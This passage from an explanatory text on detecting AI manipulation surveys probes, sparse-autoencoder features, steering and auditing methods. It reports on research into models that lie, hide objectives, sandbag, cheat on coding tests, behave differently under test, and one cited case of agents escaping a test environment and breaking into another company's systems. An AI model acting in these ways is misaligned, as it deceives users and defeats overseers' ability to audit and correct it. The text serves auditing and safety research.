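A probe for manipulation would also have to beat a classifier that sees only the text. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) built a dataset that would allow this comparison. It covers ten kinds of covert influence, including undisclosed advertising, emotional manipulation and false claims that everyone agrees. They set up two small open models to show each behaviour only when a particular topic or context came up, and made a second version of each behaviour with a different trigger.

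Srivastav and colleagues trained classifiers on *text embeddings*, lists of numbers that summarise a text. F1 fell below 0.15 for several of the ten kinds of behaviour when they appeared in contexts absent from the training data. With equal precision and recall, an F1 of 0.15 would mean that the classifier missed 85% of cases and that 85% of its flags were wrong. The classifiers also flagged many harmless replies that shared vocabulary or style with the manipulative ones.

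This doesn't show that activations would work better. Nobody appears to have tested probes on this dataset, and the probes for malicious prompts described earlier failed in much the same way. But the dataset would make a good test, because the models that wrote the replies have public weights. Researchers could train a probe on one trigger and test it on the other, alongside the text classifier. If the probe did better, the models' activations would contain something about covert influence that the text embeddings lack. The result still wouldn't establish that either model had an aim, because the labels record whether the researchers had induced the behaviour.

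### Features labelled "deception"

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for manipulation without first collecting examples of it. In 2024, Anthropic reported finding features for deception and sycophancy in one of its Claude models. A feature labeled as deception would be useful if it reliably became active when the model deceived someone.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game based on *Secret Hitler*, in which players conceal which side they are on. The prompt contained a made-up record of the game so far, in which the model was secretly the Fascist leader and the other players were demanding to know its side. Telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once, though some had as few as two attempts.

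The researchers then examined Gemma with Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders. Features that software had labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. It might have been responding to concealment, or just to a game in which everyone has a secret. Comparing its activity when a player truthfully says "I am a Liberal" could help distinguish these explanations.

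Steering also failed. DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B. Turning any of them down as far as possible didn't stop the model from lying about its side, and neither did turning up the ones they tested that way. To check that the tool worked, they turned down a feature for bananas, and the model stopped mentioning bananas.

The feature labels may be wrong. A "deception" feature could respond mainly to news stories or novels *about* deception, and a model that is lying may not represent its own words in the same way. The model may also represent a false statement in a bluffing game as ordinary play, which would make the statement a poor example of deception. Or the relevant information may be spread across many features, so that changing one at a time has little effect.

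Selecting features by what they do, instead of by their names, gives more positive results. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) picked the two features in each layer that differed most between truthful and deceptive instructions. The features in layer 16 were active almost only under truthful instructions, and the pattern reversed in layer 32. But picking the features that differ most guarantees some separation on those examples, and the features may be detecting the instruction to deceive.

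DeLeeuw and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty when studying insider trading. They compared cases where Llama made an illegal trade with cases where it refused, and the feature activations formed separate groups. The most distinctive features in the smaller of two Llama models had labels such as "securities market regulation", "trade execution code patterns" and "quantity fields in structured data". They see signs of ethical decision-making in these patterns. A simpler explanation is that making a trade and refusing one involve different subjects, a difference a reader could also see in the text.

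Sparse features don't seem to make deception much easier to detect either. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), probes on sparse features from Gemma-2-27B generally did about as well as probes on its raw activations, or slightly worse. The main exception was a test with harmful requests, where features improved some of the scores. The paper used features from only one layer.

Some researchers use steering to create manipulation. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) combines several trait directions to build a "Dark model" that produces harmful conversations. These conversations could be useful for testing a detector, but they don't show the original model's aims, because the researchers supplied the harmful tendency.

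### Why a feature's score may not predict its effect

Researchers often rank features by how strongly they are associated with a behaviour, then remove or steer the highest-ranked ones. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that a top-ranked feature can have little effect on the behaviour. When Gemma-2-9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%. They chose this example after the main analysis as a clear illustration of the problem.

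The underlying difficulty is that ordinary prompts only show what the model does at activations that actually occur. Suppose an activation has two numbers that always rise together, and a researcher records the model's tendency to frighten a user:

| Activation | Tendency to frighten |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 2 |
| (3, 3) | 3 |

At least three rules fit these results perfectly. The tendency could equal the first number, the second number, or twice the second number minus the first. But lowering the first number alone by 1 would change the tendency by −1, 0 or +1, depending on which rule is right. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two numbers are always equal in them.

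Guo and colleagues therefore use the model's *gradient*, which gives the change in output for a very small change in each number of the activation. Multiplying the gradient by the planned edit gives an estimate of the edit's effect:

predicted effect = average over prompts of (edit · gradient)

Under the third rule, the gradient is (−1, 2). The edit that lowers the first number is (−1, 0), so the predicted effect is (−1) × (−1) + 0 × 2 = 1.

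They tested both approaches on four combinations of model and autoencoder by removing one feature at a time. When removal had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases. Linear probes did so in only 17% to 35%, which is worse than guessing. Some of their failures may be predictions of no change, because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a feature that isn't active there. The low scores therefore don't mean that the probes usually predicted the opposite change.

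The gradient describes only the effect of a small edit, so it is less reliable for large ones. The experiments also used simple completion tasks, so they don't show which features matter for manipulation. But they suggest that measuring a feature's influence on the choice of words is a better way to choose candidates than relying on its name or its correlation with sales talk. For the storage-plan chatbot, researchers could calculate which features push it towards the story about lost photos and away from a table of prices, then remove those features to check.

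### The same advice with and without a hidden objective

A fairer test of a manipulation probe would keep the advice the same and change only its context. Bajwa and Poesio use a deception dataset built this way. Each of its 27 scenarios has one question and one answer, and only the situation described in the system prompt determines whether that answer is honest or deceptive.

To adapt this design to manipulation, suppose a user asks the storage-plan chatbot what happens to deleted photos. In every conversation, it gives the same true answer, that the paid plan keeps them for a year and the free plan for a month. Two things vary:

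- **The objective.** The system prompt either tells the chatbot to move users to the paid plan without revealing this, or says that another assistant has that job and this one doesn't. Both prompts therefore contain similar sales vocabulary.
- **The user's belief.** The user says either that the free plan seems good enough or that they have already decided to buy the paid one.

Researchers would apply the probe to the chatbot's answer and average the scores for each of the four combinations. The table gives invented scores and what each pattern would suggest.

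| Objective, user doubtful | Objective, user convinced | No objective, user doubtful | No objective, user convinced | What the probe probably detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | The answer's wording |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | The sales objective |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | The user's doubt |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | The objective and the doubt, separately |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The objective and the doubt in combination |

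Only the last pattern is what one would expect from a probe for an aim to change *this* user's mind. A chatbot with a sales target has nothing to change if the user is already convinced, and one without a target has no reason to change a doubtful user's mind. The fourth pattern is easy to mistake for the last, because a threshold of 3 would flag exactly the same conversations. To tell them apart, researchers can compare how much the user's doubt matters with and without the objective:

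(objective, doubtful − objective, convinced) − (no objective, doubtful − no objective, convinced)

This gives (4 − 2) − (2 − 0) = 0 for the fourth pattern and (4 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 4 for the last one. Equal scores in all four conversations would also be ambiguous, because the probe might not work. Researchers would need a second set of conversations in which the probe is known to respond.

A stricter version would give half of the chatbots the opposite objective, to quietly keep users on the free plan, instead of no objective.

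| Hidden objective | User prefers | Does the chatbot need to change the user's mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the paid plan | Free | yes |
| Sell the paid plan | Paid | no |
| Keep users on the free plan | Paid | yes |
| Keep users on the free plan | Free | no |

As in the story about Noor's milk, no weighted sum of the two cues can classify more than three of these four rows correctly. A linear probe that got all four right would show that the model had combined its objective with the user's belief. The researchers should train the probe on other products and different wording, so that it can't succeed by memorising these prompts.

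Concealment should be tested separately, because a salesperson who openly promotes the paid plan may also want to change the user's mind. The chatbot could begin half of the conversations by saying that its job is to sell the plan. It should begin the other half with an unrelated sentence of similar length, so that a lower score after the disclosure couldn't be explained by the extra sentence alone. If the probe's score were the same in both halves, the probe would be detecting persuasion in general.

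In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw its tactics and incentives explained during the conversation moved 78% less towards that objective. Some of the reduction may reflect general distrust, because the interface also warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative.

All of these comparisons use an answer that the researchers inserted, so they can't show why a model would choose it. Finding that out still requires the test described earlier, in which the chatbot writes its own answers while researchers edit its estimate of the user's belief. The best kind of direction for the edit may depend on the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio found that differences of means steered better than logistic-regression directions for deception and high-stakes situations, but worse for sycophancy.

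## Internal signals as evidence in an audit

An AI *audit* is a structured evaluation of whether a system meets some standard, such as having no hidden goals. Researchers who give a chatbot a hidden objective can check whether a probe finds it, but an auditor examines a model that someone else trained and doesn't know whether it has one. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes audits by what the auditor can see.

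| Access | What the auditor can use |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Her own prompts and the model's replies |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights and activations, with the option of training it further |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results |

Probing and steering need white-box access, or a grey-box arrangement that includes activations. As far as was publicly known in 2024, outside auditors of the leading commercial models had worked mostly with black-box access.

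### The argument for looking inside

The case for internal evidence has three premises: a model's outputs aren't enough to determine its aims, a model may behave differently when someone tests it, and its internals contain relevant information that its outputs lack.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides an objective throughout an evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They accept that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present or put bounds on a model's bias, but they object to using such tests as proof that a hidden objective is absent.

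But a high probe score can have several explanations too. Comparing matched conversations helps to tell them apart, and this comparison also works with outputs alone.

Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models distinguished tests from real use. This evidence weakens an argument in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, because a system that recognises the audit could behave differently during it.

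Probing doesn't automatically solve this problem, because the probe reads activations from the same test conversations. If the chatbot recognises the audit and gives honest advice, it may never forecast that a frightening story would work, and the probe would correctly find nothing. Internal methods help if the model still encodes its objective while behaving well, or if steering can bring out the hidden behaviour. An auditor could instead probe real conversations, but then she could also read the chatbot's replies in them.

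The third premise has the most direct support. The probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained could distinguish false denials of a hidden goal from true ones that read the same. But the model's answer probabilities, which require only grey-box access, did about as well.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much each extra level of access helps in detecting lies. The researchers trained small neural networks to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The detectors first received only the text of the reply, then also word probabilities, and then hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. Adding that layer made a crucial difference, and adding the others mattered much less. On kinds of lies that were absent from training, more access didn't always help, but larger detectors did. An auditor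 looking for covert manipulation often won't know what form it takes, so the results on unfamiliar lies may better indicate how much access would help her.

Casper and colleagues suggest that internals could also provide evidence that a model lacks a behavior. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had revealed themselves as conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any collection of examples. But a competent chatbot will almost always encode what a user has just revealed about their politics, so few models would pass this test. A similar test for manipulation would have the same problem, since honest chatbots also encode their users' beliefs and weaknesses.

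### Auditing the harm instead

An auditor can avoid the question of intent by measuring harm. She could randomly assign customers to the storage-plan chatbot or to a plain list of prices and risks, then compare what the two groups believe and buy. If the chatbot's customers more often pay for protection they don't get, the company should fix the chatbot, regardless of the model's intent. This experiment works for any kind of model, an advantage that *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* claims for black-box audits in general.

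Measuring harm gets much harder when a model targets few people. Suppose the chatbot manipulates only the 2% of users it takes to be gullible, and raises a false belief among them by 20 points out of 100. Averaged over all users, the effect is 0.4 points. In the study by Shen and colleagues, changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 22 points. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

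n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / effect)²

Detecting an effect of 0.4 points would take 16 × 55², or 48,400, people per group. If the auditor knew whom to recruit, the effect would be 20 points and she would need only about 20 people per group. A steering experiment could help her decide. If the chatbot's advice changed when she wrote "gullible" into its user model, she would know to recruit gullible users, and the trial would then measure the harm.

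Evidence of an aim also helps predict what the model will do next. If a chatbot tells the lost-photos story out of habit, it may stop frightening people once the company removes that story, but if it chooses its words to sell the plan, it may find another way to frighten them.

### Blind audits by people

In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran a blind audit of a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how its work was scored and to hide that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams investigating the model found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send prompts and read replies failed.

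Seth and Sankarapu treat this as a success for interpretability, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of internal methods, because access to the weights and access to the training data changed together. Someone who searches the training data may find the objective without looking at any activations. A cleaner trial would give one team only the weights and another only the data.

Auditors did much worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which studied models that hide their abilities, a different problem from manipulating users. One team prepared five models: two trained to underperform on tests, and three harmless ones with odd habits that might look suspicious. The auditing team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart using transcripts, prompts and deception probes. It classified one model correctly, missing one underperforming model and flagging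 all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

The probes pointed to one of the underperforming models, but they also raised false alarms. The auditors had trouble calibrating and interpreting the scores, so they didn't know when to trust them. The false alarms were visible because the audit included harmless models. If every model had been underperforming, an auditor who flagged all of them would have appeared accurate.

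### AuditBench

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. It audited 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter users, some try to make them emotionally attached, and some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with fictional documents that describe the model as having it. They then trained each model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two teaching methods and two methods of suppressing confessions.

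The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It audited each model 16 times with each tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the target. The three best tools each had a second language model write up to 100 varied inputs at once and showed the agent how the target responded, without using activations. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of audits when the inputs were raw text for the target to continue, 53.2% when the target had to write the *user's* messages, and 51.6% when the tool wrote the first words of the target's reply.

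The five internal tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average change from an internal tool, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | weaker | +6.7 |
| Conversations | weaker | about 0 |
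| Documents | stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | stronger | −3.8 |

These changes cancel out almost exactly, so on average an internal tool gave the agent no advantage over chatting. One tool, steering towards honesty, accounts for much of this result because it lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. The published figures imply that the other four averaged about 3 points above chatting alone. Sheshadri and colleagues did not give the agent a linear probe for deception, so the benchmark doesn't show whether one would have helped.

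Some individual results were much better than the averages. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when users discussed specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits by chatting alone. It found it in 8 with sparse-autoencoder features, which pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with activation oracles. But two of the tools that used no activations each helped it find the behaviour in 15.

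The behaviours closest to manipulating a user, flattery and emotional bonding, show up in ordinary replies, and the agent reliably found them by chatting. Selective behaviour was harder to find. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Chatting rarely revealed this, and no internal tool helped. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. This clue led the agent to the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 audits of the versions trained less strongly not to confess.

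### Why a good detector may not help

Tools that produced good evidence in separate tests often failed to improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three explanations for it.

In two-thirds of the audits that offered a simple text-completion tool, the agent never tried it. When the agent could write the first words of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway.

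A noisy tool can also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued those false leads instead of asking better questions. This resembles the false alarms in the game that Taylor and colleagues ran, except that here the tool produced the misleading evidence.

Finally, the agent may see the right evidence and not know what it means. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the specific tests. Sparse-autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for that kind of cheating.

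The last explanation matters most for probes, because a high AUROC only shows that a probe works once someone has decided what to look for, and deciding that is often the hardest part of an audit.

A more capable agent might make better use of internal tools than these results suggest. But narrow training of this kind can leave unusually clear traces inside a model, so behaviours that develop more gradually may be harder to find. Every model in the benchmark also has a hidden behaviour, and the agent loses nothing for nine wrong guesses. The benchmark therefore measures how often a tool helps find a real problem, but not how often it leads to a false accusation.

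### False alarms in a million replies

False accusations become a serious problem when manipulation is rare. Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies, 1,000 of which are manipulative. A probe has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, which is within the range that Seth and Sankarapu cite for deception probes in realistic scenarios. It flags 950 of the manipulative replies, but also 9,990 of the 999,000 innocent ones. The share of flags that are correct is

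950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

Flags are very useful for deciding which replies to read first. A reviewer can expect to find about nine manipulative replies among 100 flagged ones, but would probably find none among 100 chosen at random. Anyone who treated a flag as proof of manipulation, however, would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. For 99% of them to be correct, it would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one flag per 100,000 innocent replies. If a probe flags none of *n* innocent replies, its true false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, so confirming a rate of 0.001% would require about 300,000 innocent replies without a single flag.

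She could also look where manipulation is more likely, such as conversations with undecided customers near the end of a sales period. The table keeps recall and the false-positive rate the same.

| Manipulative replies per million | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

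The false-positive rate may be higher, though, in conversations about money and loss, which contain more of the words that set off a probe by mistake.

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the probe. If it has the same recall and false-positive rate as the probe, and its errors are unrelated to the probe's, both tests would flag about 903 manipulative replies and 100 innocent ones, so 90% of the replies flagged by both would be manipulative. Two probes trained on the same examples would probably share many errors, so the gain would be smaller. A probe and a test of behaviour are more likely to make different mistakes.

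Judging the whole model by its total number of flags is risky for a related reason. The chatbot in this example gets 10,940 flags, while one that never manipulates would get about 10,000 at a 1% false-positive rate. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large over a million replies, but a small difference in the false-positive rate could. If the subject matter of a non-manipulative chatbot's conversations raised its rate to 1.1%, it would get about 11,000 flags, more than the manipulative one. An auditor could therefore rely on the total only if they knew the false-positive rate for this particular kind of conversation to well within a tenth of a percentage point.

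### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs access to the activations, and permission to change them if she wants to steer the model. The weights don't have to leave the developer's computers. Casper and colleagues describe an interface that runs the auditor's code on the model without letting her copy the model. She could first develop that code on a mock version. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities, under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules. Seth and Sankarapu propose running the audit in secure hardware that keeps the weights sealed. They think this is feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for those with 405 billion or more.

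Auditors usually get much less. Seth and Sankarapu read the EU AI Act as expecting only behavioural tests and documentation as evidence under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Goyal and colleagues describe an investigation that followed the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment and their break-in to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

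The auditor should fix her thresholds before she sees any results. Otherwise she could try many layers, probes and cut-offs and report whichever supports her suspicion. Seth and Sankarapu propose minimum standards that the developer can't negotiate down:

- A linear probe must reach an AUROC of at least 0.95 on new examples.
- Disabling the components thought to produce the behaviour must change it by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
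- A comparison of the model before and after training must show that the relevant signal emerged during safety training.

The auditor would publish the outcome whether or not the developer's evidence held up.

Requiring three kinds of evidence is sensible, because a probe that reads information the model doesn't use would fail the second standard. But an AUROC of 0.95 doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate, so the auditor should set a limit on that rate separately. The proposal also covers only claims of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", such as refusing to help make biological weapons. It doesn't cover the claim "this model has no hidden aim to manipulate users", even though the paper's main criticism is that auditors can't verify an absence. A company could instead claim that its chatbot tells anxious and calm users the same things about the free plan's reliability.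 An auditor could check that claim, but it is much narrower.

She also needs to test her methods on model organisms, to see whether she can find a hidden objective that is known to be there. She should run the same tests on harmless models with the same sales vocabulary and some odd habits, to measure how often she wrongly flags a harmless model. Neither group will perfectly resemble the model under audit, so she should use several kinds, trained in different ways. The differences between the groups in AuditBench show how misleading a single kind can be.

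The auditor should also compare the probe with text-only baselines, including a capable language model. If one of them does as well, the probe may still take less compute, but it isn't evidence of anything the text doesn't show.

The most convincing internal finding is one that leads to a new behavioural test. In the case of the model that opposed AI regulation, the agent used the features to choose its questions, and the model's answers then revealed the bias, which the features alone didn't prove. A probe might show that the storage-plan chatbot encodes which customers are anxious, and steering might show that this affects its advice. The auditor could then predict that anxious customers hear more about lost photos, and check this in conversations she hasn't yet examined. If the prediction held, she would have evidence that didn't depend on the probe. If the probe kept flagging replies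 but no behavioural test found a problem, she couldn't tell a well-hidden aim from a false alarm, and should report the question as open.

Training a model against a probe can weaken the probe's signal without removing the behaviour, so an auditor should ask whether the developer has done this.

### Intent in the EU AI Act

A regulator's auditor may not have to prove intent. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. As Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes it, the ban covers techniques used "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person". Because of the words "or the effect", a system can break the rule even if nobody designed it to distort behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission's original proposal covered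 only systems intended to modify behaviour, and lawmakers widened it.

The Commission's guidelines don't make purpose a requirement, even though the Act also refers to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines focus on whether a technique can manipulate people, for instance by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological vulnerabilities. The ban can therefore apply when the provider meant no harm, unless the manipulation was incidental and the provider had taken appropriate precautions. DLA Piper (2025) also reads the draft guidelines as not requiring human intent to deceive. The intent discussed throughout is that of the people who provide or use the system, not the model's.

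The ban also requires that the technique appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. A probe can't establish any of this, because it measures the chatbot's internal signals and not the effects on the customer. The storage-plan chatbot may well fall outside the ban even if it manipulates people on purpose, since an unnecessary plan that costs less than a cup of coffee a week may not be a significant harm to any one customer. However, the guidelines do take scale and cumulative effects into account.

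Article 5(1)(b) contains a second ban, on systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Like the first, it covers a system's effects as well as its objectives. Researchers have read and edited both age and economic status in user models. If a chatbot offered worse loans when a researcher lowered only its estimate of the user's income, that would help show it was exploiting poverty, but the regulator would still have to show distorted behaviour and likely harm to real people.

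Internal evidence could matter most where the guidelines make exceptions. They do not prohibit a system that misleads people through *hallucination* (generating false information by mistake) if the provider has warned users that this can happen. From the transcript alone, a false claim that the free plan often loses files could be a hallucination or a knowing falsehood. If a well-tested probe indicated that the model treated the claim as false, the provider would find it harder to call it a mistake. Similarly, if a company's own tests had shown its chatbot giving gullible users different advice, the company would struggle to argue that the resulting harm was incidental.
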